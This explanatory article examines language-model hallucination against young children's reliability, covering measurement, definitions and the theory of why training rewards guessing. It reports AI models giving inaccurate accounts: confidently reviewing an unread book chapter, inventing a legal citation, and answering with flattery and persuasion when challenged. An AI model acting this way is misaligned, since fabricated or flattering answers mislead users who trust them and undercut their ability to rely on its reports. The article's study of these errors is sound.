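# Hallucination in language models compared with the reliability of young children, and how both are measured

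## The claim that chatbots are less reliable than toddlers

A language model is a computer program trained first to predict the next piece of text and then to answer people. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer a wide range of questions correctly, but they sometimes make a false or unsupported statement as confidently as a true one. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination, though they disagree about which errors the word covers.

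Some critics consider language models less reliable than small children, because a toddler who doesn't know the answer might say so. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suspects that the models are wrong less often than people in general. These claims mostly don't conflict, because the critics are concerned with whether a speaker admits not knowing rather than how often it is wrong.

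### The Doctor Fry test

The toddler comparison has a very small experiment behind it. In 2026 a critic of language models searched a local bookshop for a book that no model would know, and found a second-hand copy of *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's 1977 life of a headmaster of Berkhamsted School who later became Dean of Lincoln. The print run was 2,000 copies. The critic found no sign that anyone had digitised the book, and trial questions to several leading models suggested that none of them had access to the text. The models did very well on questions about Fry himself, using scraps of information online, so the critic asked about the book instead.

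The reported answers came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes as the company's flagship model. The critic tried it at several reasoning levels, from "Light" to "Extra High". At higher levels, the model writes more intermediate text before it answers. In the prompt, the critic said they were reading *Doctor Fry* and had just finished the chapter on Fry's time teaching at Durham, then asked what the model thought of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities.

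A correct reply would have been "I can't see that chapter," but no level gave it. The answer at Extra High called Winterbottom's assessment "slightly generous" and attributed this to a biographer's admiration for his subject. Some of the surrounding material came from actual searching, including a Durham School register that listed Fry in the cricket XI in 1869 and 1870, his rowing and mountaineering, and Winterbottom's own account of writing the book. But the question was about the contents of one chapter, and the critic judged that the answer got almost nothing right about them. The other levels gave much the same reply.

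The critic then repeated the prompt, adding a request for epistemic humility and no unsubstantiated claims. One setting, "Low", now produced a statement that it could not access the text and so could not reach a firm conclusion. The other settings gave the same verdicts in softer wording, describing the conclusions as "cautious" or "tentative". That may be worse than no change, since a reader will take "tentative" to mean that the speaker has looked at the evidence and found it weak.

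The critic argued that a toddler asked the same question might say "I don't know", stare blankly, or make up something that would fool nobody. Any of these would mislead the questioner less than the model's answer did.

That last step is a guess, because no child took part. Psychologists have studied what young children do with questions they can't answer, and the results depend a good deal on how the adult words the question. (Strictly, a toddler is aged one to three, and many toddlers could not follow a question about a biographer's opinion of a cricketer. A test with spoken questions really needs children of about three to six.)

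The test was also small. It used one book, one prompt with one variation, and one model, and the critic doesn't describe repeating the same prompt at the same setting. The critic kept the details of the errors private so the test could be reused on later models, which is sensible, but readers without the book can't check the grading. The critic also doesn't say which version of the model was tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), ChatGPT got a new version of Sol on 6 August while two other products kept the July version.

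The Doctor Fry answers look less like a fluke beside a much larger test described in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, put more than 22,000 prompts to a range of models, worded as members of the public might word them ("How do I apply for universal credit?"), and compared the replies with official government sources. Many of the replies were correct. But the chatbots rarely replied that they didn't know, and they attempted every query, even when the resulting answer was incomplete or wrong. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrongly told users that they needed a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. The other models included Claude-4.5-Haiku, Gemini-3-Flash and ChatGPT-4o, which were cheaper or older than the flagships of the time, so the result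 may not apply to the strongest systems.

### Amodei's claim about humans

In May 2025, Amodei answered a question about hallucination at Anthropic's first developer event. He said that it depends on how you measure it, that he suspected "AI models probably hallucinate less than humans", and that the models do so "in more surprising ways". Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports his reply, quoting the technology news site TechCrunch.

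This is a hedged suspicion from the head of a company that sells such models. He gave no figures and did not say which humans he meant or what questions they would have to answer. He was also referring to the models of early 2025, which are now several generations old.

The qualification about measurement matters because Amodei could be right about one test and wrong about another, even with the same model. Suppose a model and a group of adults must answer a few thousand trivia questions from memory. The model will very likely make fewer mistakes, because it has absorbed far more trivia. But if the questions are about a chapter that neither the model nor the adults have read, most adults would presumably say that they hadn't read it, and the model, if it behaves as Sol did, would review the chapter.

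As an example of the "surprising ways", Business Today mentions a recent lawsuit between Anthropic and music publishers. Claude produced a false citation that ended up in a legal filing, and Anthropic's lawyers had to apologise. People get references wrong too, but readers don't expect a neatly formatted citation to be invented.

So Amodei and the critic can both be right. How much a speaker misleads people depends on how often it makes false statements and how often listeners believe them. Suppose a child gives 30 false answers to 100 questions and the adult listening believes one of them, while a model gives 5 false answers to 100 questions and the user believes four. The model is wrong a sixth as often but causes four times as many false beliefs. The critic's remark about toddlers depends almost entirely on how often listeners believe false answers, which neither Amodei nor the critic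 measured.

There is some reason to think that people often believe chatbots' false answers. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that people easily catch obvious hallucinations, but that false answers that sound convincing cause trouble. It describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The harder they pushed back, the more the model's replies relied on persuasion, including flattery. Expertise offers little protection either. An editor would seldom miss a four-year-old's invented answer, but Axios also reports that the New York Times found several confabulated or misattributed quotations in a book about how AI reshapes reality.

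### How a model comes to give an answer

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains pre-training, the first stage of training, with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early on, the model fills the gap more or less at random. Over a vast number of such sentences, the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters, or weights) so that plausible words such as "right" or "around" become more probable and implausible ones less so. The result is a very large set of numbers, with no stored copy of the texts. OpenAI puts the scale of pre-training at trillions of words, and a single new model can occupy a supercomputer for months.

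After pre-training, a model continues text. Developers then train it to answer people in a second stage, post-training, for which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes several techniques. Developers train the model further on selected examples. They also have people judge its outputs, and the training procedure rewards the kinds of output people preferred and penalises the kinds they didn't. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, the reward can depend on correctness instead.

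A trained model produces its reply one piece at a time, choosing at each step among the words it has scored as likely. The process is the same whether the user asks about a fact that appeared in ten thousand training documents or a chapter that appeared in none. The model will produce "I don't know" only if training has made those words likely enough at that point. The choice also involves some chance, which is why, as OpenAI notes, the same question can get different answers.

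A closed-book question is one that the model must answer from its parameters alone, without looking anything up. With search, the surrounding software fetches web pages and adds their text to the model's input before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds web access and other components. Abstention means that a model or a child declines to answer or says "I don't know".

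The model used search on the Doctor Fry question, so the question was not closed-book. It was unanswerable for the model because neither its parameters nor the web contained the chapter. The only good reply was to abstain. Search may have done some harm, because the real details about cricket teams and rowing crews made the invented part easier to believe.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

A reliable speaker might be one who is usually right, one who admits ignorance, or one who is right every time. Confusing these does little harm in conversation, but a test has to separate them. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a chatbot benchmark from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, gives separate scores for factuality, transparency (which includes communicating uncertainty), consistency, timeliness and civic responsibility. Full Fact's staff asked leading models the same questions every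 day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but there were a handful of clear failures of consistency.

Average scores can hide inconsistent answers. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) reports a study in which Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and his colleagues asked ChatGPT to label more than 700 claims true or false. It got about 80% right. Guessing would get 50% right, so the researchers corrected for chance, which lowered the score to 60% (30 of the 50 percentage points between chance and a perfect score). They also asked each question ten times with the same wording. For several claims, ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times, so someone who asked only once would have seen a confident answer and no sign of the inconsistency.

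A single exchange can go wrong in all three senses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) in full citation, gives the example of

 a birthday that researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for in May 2025, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. On three attempts the model gave three different dates, all of them wrong. Someone who knows a birthday gives the same date each time, so the scatter was itself a sign that the model should have abstained.

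Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* presents a benchmark of 544 elementary text and image prompts, designed to test whether a model answers them correctly on every attempt, including when the prompts vary slightly.

Whether a child or a model ranks higher can easily depend on the measure, as the Doctor Fry episode shows. The models did well on facts about Fry's life, which a toddler wouldn't know, but the toddler would do better on the unread chapter if the critic's guess about toddlers is right. To see how much the rankings can differ, suppose a child and a model each get 100 questions: 40 on general knowledge, 40 on objects on a table (the model gets a photograph), and 20 on a book that neither has seen.

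| Invented results | Child | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all 100 | 42 | 73 |
| False answers, out of all 100 | 15 | 25 |
| "I don't know", out of all 100 | 43 | 2 |
| False answers, as a share of attempted questions | 26% | 26% |
| "I don't know", out of the 20 on the unseen book | 15 | 2 |

The model hardly ever abstains, so it gives far more correct answers than the child and also more false ones. The child therefore looks more reliable when false answers are counted as a share of all questions, but the two look equally reliable when only attempted questions are counted.

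The table doesn't show how many questions the model or a child would answer correctly every time they were asked, and this can't be calculated from its figures. Suppose the model got 36 of the 40 object questions right, or 90%. If its errors are random, the chance of answering a question correctly ten times in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so it would get only about 14 of the 40 right all ten times. If it always misses the same four questions, it would get 36. By the same arithmetic, a child who got 38 right could score anywhere from 24 to 38, so either might do better on this measure. The only way to find out is to ask each question repeatedly, which is difficult with children because they may take the repetition as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

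## Deciding which false answers count as hallucinations

To measure how often a model hallucinates, researchers first have to decide which answers to count. They first used the word "hallucination" for programs that summarised or translated a text. It meant anything in the output that the source text didn't support, so a grader could find one just by comparing the output with the source. Chatbots often answer without a source text, so researchers now also use the word for statements that are factually wrong.

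*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which conflict with facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the user's text or request, or with another part of the same reply. Its examples of factuality hallucinations include the claims that Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone and that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. A summary is unfaithful if it puts the origin of the Nile in a mountain range when the original passage puts it in the Great Lakes region of central Africa.

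An answer can be true but unfaithful to the user's request. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a user asks a model to translate the question "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, and the model replies that the capital is Paris.

In December 2024, Google's AI overview, the summary at the top of its search results, gave a plot and release date for a film that didn't exist, *Encanto 2: A New Generation*. The details came from a website where fans post ideas for sequels. Simon Willison's *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”* records that some readers objected when he called this a hallucination, because the model had summarised its source correctly. He agreed about the model, but still counted the answer as a hallucination by Google's system as a whole because it made a false statement about the world. Both judgments seem reasonable, so a tester has to decide whether to test the model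 or the whole system.

An older distinction concerns only the supplied text. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the text, while an extrinsic one adds something that the text neither supports nor rules out. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) illustrates this with a Spanish sentence about a boy who jumps over a creek. Translating "boy" as "girl" is intrinsic, and translating "creek" as "large creek" is extrinsic. The creek may well have been large, so an extrinsic hallucination isn't necessarily false.

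The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations works poorly for closed-book questions. Any informative answer to "When did the First World War start?" goes beyond the prompt, so every correct answer would count as extrinsic. Huang and colleagues avoid this by letting outside knowledge support a statement too, but then the grader has to check facts about the world.

Neither distinction depends on how confident the answer sounds. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors. They examined 91 papers from five major conferences, published between 2021 and 2025, with "hallucination" in the title. In 32 of them, the definition required a confident or plausible error. Another 36 counted any factual error, however hedged, while 19 counted unfaithful output and 4 counted inconsistent output.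 Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work did so.

Their definition also has a problem case, because they treat a response as confident unless it explicitly expresses uncertainty. A single hedge can therefore keep a false answer from counting as a hallucination. GPT-5.6 Sol gave "tentative" verdicts on a chapter of *Doctor Fry* that it couldn't read. Those verdicts would probably not count, although they may mislead a reader more than blunt ones would.

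### One question, six replies

Suppose a user gives a model the sentence "Alexander Graham Bell invented the telephone, and Thomas Edison later improved its transmitter", then asks, "In what year did Edison invent the telephone?" The table lists six possible replies and shows which count as hallucinations under five definitions. The book in the fifth reply is made up.

| Reply | Wrong answer | Any false claim | Contradicts the sentence | Goes beyond the sentence | Confident wrong answer |
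|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He didn't. Bell invented it, in 1876." | no | no | no | yes | no |
| "He didn't. Bell invented it, in 1886." | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "I'm not sure, but I think Bell invented it in 1886." | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| "I don't know." | no | no | no | no | no |
| "He didn't. Bell did, in 1876, according to Harold Pim's *Wires over Boston*." | no | yes | no | yes | no |
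| "Edison invented it in 1876." | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Replies counted** | **3** | **4** | **1** | **5** | **2** |

The same six replies contain anywhere from one to five hallucinations, depending on the definition. The correct reply counts as a hallucination under "goes beyond the sentence" because the supplied sentence doesn't give a year. A grader who checks only the answer gives full marks to the reply with the invented book, though a false citation can do damage, as it did for Anthropic's lawyers.

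If the user asks the question without supplying the sentence, the only text a reply can be faithful to is the question itself, which wrongly assumes that Edison invented the telephone. A grader who treated the question as the source would reward the last reply for agreeing with that assumption and penalise the correct reply for contradicting it.

The most useful measure for comparing models with children is probably how often each gives a confident wrong answer, with hedged errors and invented sources counted separately. This measure comes closest to the critic's complaint that models mislead people. Invented sources need a separate count because they make an answer more believable, and because few four-year-olds cite books, so models and children can't be compared on them.

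### Whether rewording the question fixes the answer

People who know that Noah built the ark will often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. They have the right knowledge, but the question doesn't bring it out. Kim and colleagues apply the term to language models, and use "confabulation" for errors that persist however the question is worded.

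To tell the two apart, they ask the same question many times in different ways. They used 30 rewordings that added no hints, several instructions about how to answer, and five decoding settings, which control how much chance enters into the choice of each word. All of this happens at inference time, meaning that the model's parameters stay the same and it receives no new information. If the model gets the original question right, there is no error to label. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels:

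- semantic illusion, if at least one attempt produces the correct answer;
- expressed uncertainty, if no attempt is correct but at least one includes an "I don't know" or a similar hedge;
- confabulation, if every attempt is wrong and none expresses uncertainty.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. The models tested were Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which are small and much less capable than the flagship models of 2026. The questions were closed-book trivia.

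With ten rewordings, 62% of the questions that the models had failed to answer correctly were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. These figures come from instructions that asked for an answer and nothing else. The researchers then added one more instruction, which told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions hardly changed, at 64%. So most of the confabulations depended on prompts that left no room to abstain. (One expression of uncertainty among all the attempts is enough to change the label, so this doesn't mean that the models abstained regularly.)

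The labels do help predict which errors can be fixed. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, without giving them the rewordings. Correction methods based on the model's uncertainty fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge did better on confabulations, fixing about 20%.

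On a scale from 0 to 1, the uncertainty-based detectors gave an average hallucination score of 0.61 to expressed uncertainty, 0.54 to confabulations and 0.43 to semantic illusions. Individual methods varied widely, but on average the highest scores went to answers that Kim and colleagues don't count as hallucinations. A detector could therefore do well on an ordinary benchmark mostly by flagging answers in which the model had already expressed uncertainty.

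One weakness of the test is that a single correct answer counts as evidence that the knowledge was accessible. Suppose a model has no information about the answer to a question and has a 5% chance of guessing it on each attempt. Over 30 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, and the question would then count as a semantic illusion. The researchers checked that the rewordings didn't give the answer away, but that doesn't rule out luck. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly and Llama 13%. Both rates are higher than the 5% in my example, but half of the semantic illusions fall below the median, and some of those may well have been counted because of lucky guesses.

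The labels also apply to questions, not individual replies, which has odd results. If a model outputs "I don't know" for the original question and then gets one rewording right, the formal definition classes this as a semantic illusion, and therefore a hallucination. The Doctor Fry question has the reverse problem. In one setting, the model's reply stated that it couldn't access the text, but only after the critic had asked for humility. If the settings and the added request count as test conditions, the question falls under expressed uncertainty, and the confident reviews of an unread chapter aren't hallucinations. The test is better suited to choosing how to fix an error than to counting how often users receive errors.

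### What the rival names imply

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. Language models don't have senses in the relevant way, so almost everyone in the dispute agrees that the word is a metaphor when applied to them, and many think it is a bad one.

"Confabulation" is a common replacement for "hallucination". Doctors use it for patients who produce false memories without meaning to deceive. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, favour it partly because it doesn't imply perception and because healthy people also fill gaps in their memories. Applied to a model, the term suggests that information is missing and that nothing in the model detects the gap. Evidence that models detect when they lack information would count against the term.

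Sui and colleagues also argue that hallucinations resemble human storytelling. They used a classifier to score how story-like the replies were in three dialogue datasets, and hallucinated replies scored higher on average in all three. These results are weak evidence about models. In FaithDial, hallucinated replies averaged 0.620 and truthful ones 0.518, but people had written the original replies. In HaluEval, where ChatGPT generated the hallucinated replies, the averages were much closer, at 0.655 for hallucinated replies and 0.638 for truthful ones.

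Scott Alexander prefers the term "shameless guesses" to "hallucinations" (*Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He compares a model to a pupil who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin and writes "Thomas Edison" in case it's right. Most pupils would be too embarrassed to invent a whole essay this way, but embarrassment doesn't stop a model. Calling an answer a guess implies that the model has some internal sign that the answer is unlikely to be right. Repeating the question is a rough way to check whether it was guessing. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one birthday, which look like guesses, whereas a model that named Edison as the inventor of the telephone every time would look mistaken.

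Alexander originally planned to call hallucinations lies. He reports that researchers have seen features related to deception become active while a model hallucinates. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that seems to correspond to a concept. Friends talked him out of the word because the model isn't hiding a better answer. Their objection seems right. A feature that researchers associate with deception might also become active during fiction or guesswork, so its presence alone wouldn't show that the model was lying.

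In 2024, the philosopher Michael Townsen Hicks and his colleagues proposed the term "bullshit", meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They explain in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that the term applies even when the model's statements are true. All the informative replies in the telephone table would count, including the correct one, so the term is useless for measuring an error rate.

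The claim that language models are indifferent to truth is also difficult to test. Developers reward models for correct answers in mathematics and programming, so truth has some influence on what the models produce. Hicks and colleagues could reply that a bullshitter can be accurate without caring about accuracy. A better test would use questions on which the true answer sounds less plausible than a false one. If a model consistently gave the true answer, "indifferent to truth" would be a poor description of its behaviour, whether or not it can care about truth.

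Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit", even as metaphors, because they think chatbot errors shouldn't be explained by looking to the human mind. Berberette and colleagues instead borrow more terms from psychology. When they asked Llama 2 7B to describe detritivores (animals that feed on dead matter) and then cite a source, it named and summarised a paper that doesn't exist. They call this source amnesia, after the human tendency to remember a fact but forget where it came from. The comparison is loose, since people with source amnesia don't usually invent a paper.

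Mike Caulfield, whom Willison quotes, complains that "hallucination" used to mean material a model made up from nothing, but people now use it for any error or imperfect summary, which he thinks makes the word nearly worthless. He has a point, but a new name alone wouldn't solve this. A grader who switched to "confabulation" would still have to decide how to classify a correct date with an invented book attached.

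### Mistakes, guesses, false memories, pretend play and lies

Children's false statements need sorting too. Suppose a four-year-old says, "There's a fox in the garden," and there isn't. The child may have mistaken a ginger cat for a fox, or guessed when an adult asked what was rustling outside. The child may sincerely remember a fox that was only in a story, which would be a false memory. The child could also be playing a game, or lying to get the adult away from the biscuits. A transcript would show the same words in every case.

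Mistakes and guesses have fairly clear counterparts in models. A model can learn a falsehood from its training text and repeat it consistently, or it can produce one of many plausible answers when it has learned nothing useful. Asking the same question repeatedly helps to distinguish the two in a model, but it may itself change a child's answer.

Children's false memories have only a partial counterpart in language models. A child's false memory is about something that supposedly happened to the child, while a model answering a trivia question has no experience to misremember. The closest similarity is suggestibility, the tendency to include in one's report what an interviewer has implied or asserted. Berberette and colleagues use the same word for models that absorb false information from a prompt, as in the reply that accepts Edison as the inventor of the telephone. A child may go on believing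 a false suggestion, but a model that accepts one in one conversation may have no trace of it in the next.

Pretend play corresponds to fiction or role-play that a user has requested, and neither should count as an error. Pretence becomes a problem when it is no longer labelled as pretence. The fans who invented *Encanto 2* were playing, and everyone on their website knew it, but Google's summary presented it as a real film. Similarly, a child who has been playing a game with an experimenter could keep pretending when answering the next question if nobody makes it clear that the game is over.

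Lying is the most doubtful counterpart to hallucination. A liar believes a statement is false and wants someone else to believe it. If a model answers correctly when the question is reworded, it could produce the right answer, but that doesn't show that it lied. Honest people who know that Noah built the ark also miss the error in the Moses question. A stronger case for lying would need false answers that appeared only when they served some goal.

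An experimenter can at least control what a child has seen. If a child looks inside a box and then says, "I don't know what's in it," the child may well be lying, but a scorer who saw only the transcript would record an honest abstention.

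## Why training leads models to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 preprint that included the three wrong birthdays, also offers a mathematical explanation of why models guess. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, all then at OpenAI, wrote it with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. Nature published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

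A theorem shows that pre-training would lead a model to produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true. After pre-training, benchmarks that count only correct answers give developers a reason to prefer models that guess. This second claim rests on an argument about incentives rather than a proof.

### Producing true statements is as hard as recognising them

A model trained on error-free text could avoid falsehoods by repeating that text word for word or by answering "I don't know" to everything. But pre-training teaches a model to give each possible text roughly the probability it has in real writing, and neither of these models would do that. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that comes reasonably close to those probabilities will produce falsehoods wherever it can't tell true statements from false ones.

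Their proof uses the model as a classifier, a program that sorts statements into valid and invalid. Half of the test statements are true ones, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are false ones picked at random. The classifier labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The bound is then

*G* ≥ 2*C* − |V|/|E| − δ

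where

- *G* is the generation error rate, the probability that a statement the model produces is false;
- *C* is the share of test statements that the classifier labels wrongly;
- |V| is the number of plausible statements that are valid, including "I don't know";
- δ is a measure of miscalibration, the gap between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

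The proof starts with the false statements that the classifier wrongly accepts. Each has a probability of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, because otherwise the classifier would reject it. These statements are therefore at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test.

The true statements that the classifier wrongly rejects are twice as common in real text as in the test, because only half of the test statements are true. If the model is calibrated, the statements below the threshold have about the same total probability in its output as in real text. But each of them has a probability of at most 1/|E| in the model's output, so the true ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|. False statements must make up the rest.

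A single birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the training text doesn't give someone's birthday, so the model gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the correct date, which makes up half the test, so *C* is 1/2. Nothing is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The valid statements are the correct date and "I don't know", so |V| is 2. The bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.45%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.73%.

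If the model always answered "I don't know", its error rate would be zero. The bound would still hold because δ would be 1. All of the model's output would lie above the threshold, and none of the real text would, since people who write about someone's birthday usually give the date.

Calibration here concerns the probabilities that a model gives to texts, not how confident its wording sounds. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pre-training. If the model gave too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which the preprint reprints, fit this. They show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (the reward-based part of post-training) and less so afterwards.

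Missing information is only one reason the classifier might fail. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes letters hard to count, and more facts in the training text wouldn't have helped much. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1.

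### Birthdays that appear once

A model that has seen enough text rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so seeing a million of them doesn't help a model predict another. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues replace the classifier's error rate with the share of questions that the training text answers exactly once. They call these questions singletons. A person's birthday is a singleton if, for example, the person is mentioned only in an obituary that gives the date. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pre-trained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because every capital appears many times.

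The 20% is a share of training examples, not of people. Suppose the training text contains 100 statements of birthdays, one for each of 20 people and ten for each of eight celebrities. The singleton rate is 20/100, or 20%, even though 20 of the 28 people (71%) appear only once.

The errors needn't fall on those 20 people either. Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen, even once, and errs only on people whose birthdays never appeared. The singletons matter because they indicate how common such people are. If we set aside each of the 100 statements in turn, 80 are about someone who appears in the other 99, and 20 are about someone who doesn't. So after 99 statements, the chance that the next one is about somebody new is roughly 20%. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

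With the small print included, the bound is

*G* ≥ *s* − 2/*k* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the singleton rate, *k* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has (364 for birthdays) and *N* is the number of training examples. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the second term takes off about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, which leaves 18% before any miscalibration. With a million examples, only 7.7% is left. With 10,000, the result is negative and the bound guarantees nothing. (For the case with 100 million examples, the calibrated model that memorises birthdays has an error rate of at most 20.1%, so the lower bound can't be raised much.)

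The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way. The answers are assumed to be random and independent of one another. According to Kalai and colleagues, relaxing these assumptions would probably raise the error rate, at least where the text contains mistakes or states a fact in several ways.

The more important assumption for a tester is that questions come up as often in the test as in the training text. The same model would make far fewer errors on celebrities' birthdays than on those of people in local obituaries. The 20% error rate depends on whose birthdays the test includes, so it won't hold for every list of birthday questions.

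Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem already covers text that includes such answers. A calibrated model learns how often writers abstain on a given question, but writers abstain when they lack the information themselves, and the person who wrote the obituary knew the date.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). It did not cover prompts or "I don't know" answers, so it described a model that produces statements without being asked a question.

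### Tests of the singleton prediction

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the prediction on models simple enough to control completely. They took film facts from IMDb, each a list of actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and varied how often each fact appeared in the training data. The models were bigram models, which generate each item from the previous one alone, so they can easily attach the wrong director to a real film. Each model trained on 10,000 statements and generated 10,000 of its own.

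As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in roughly a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The theory predicts this rise, but the rule of thumb suggests it should be twice as large. On that line, a 20% share of one-off facts corresponds to a hallucination rate of about 10%, while the rule suggests 20%.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, and miscalibration rose with the share of facts that appeared only once. But Miao and Kearns didn't strictly test whether the bound held. They found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the type of model and the data, so they used the formula as a guide. They also fine-tuned larger language models on short biographies and again found more hallucination when more facts appeared only once. The tests therefore support the trend, but they don't show that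 a particular model will make 20% errors if 20% of the facts in its training data appear only once.

A second experiment tested the role of calibration. If calibration forces a model to spread some probability over things it hasn't seen, then making it overconfident about things it has seen should reduce hallucination. To make models overconfident in this way, Miao and Kearns repeated a small part of the training data, as little as 5%. Hallucination fell by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy, and the drop was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations. This is fairly good evidence that the theory has identified a real trade-off.

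The paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match Kalai and Vempala. They invented the theory and know it well, but a sceptic would also want a test that they did not help judge.

Citations fit the singleton result less well. People usually mention a book or article many times, in CVs, on web pages and in other articles, so few references should be singletons. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the result gives only a minimum error rate. Neural networks may store titles unreliably, in which case inventing a reference is more like miscounting letters than like getting an unknown birthday wrong.

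That is a fair reply, but it makes the theory hard to test on real models. A high error rate can always be due to a poor model, so it is never evidence against the bound. But a well-calibrated model with an error rate clearly below its singleton rate would show that the theorem's assumptions don't describe real training. Measuring the singleton rate would require access to the training text, which developers of leading models seldom give.

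### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The claim that "calibrated language models must hallucinate" applies only to calibrated models, and post-training can change a model's calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a system that never hallucinates. It uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers to answer what it can, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. OpenAI's web summary of the same title states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

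The database would be a very limited chatbot, however. The preprint cites two theoretical papers, by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025), which show that for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full variety of valid output. A model can therefore avoid hallucination entirely, but it would probably be less broadly useful than people expect.

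Abstaining well does not necessarily require a larger model. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can abstain, while a model that knows some has to estimate whether its answer is right, which is harder.

Language models often guess when they could abstain, even after post-training, which is supposed to discourage confident falsehoods. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered wrongly. One answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another was an investment fund, and the third began "Perfect Guard Group".

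### One point for a right answer, nothing for anything else

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a probability *c* of being right, a guess earns *c* points on average, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever *c* is above zero. A random guess at a birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that guessed would score about ten points more than one that abstained, but it would also give about 3,640 false answers.

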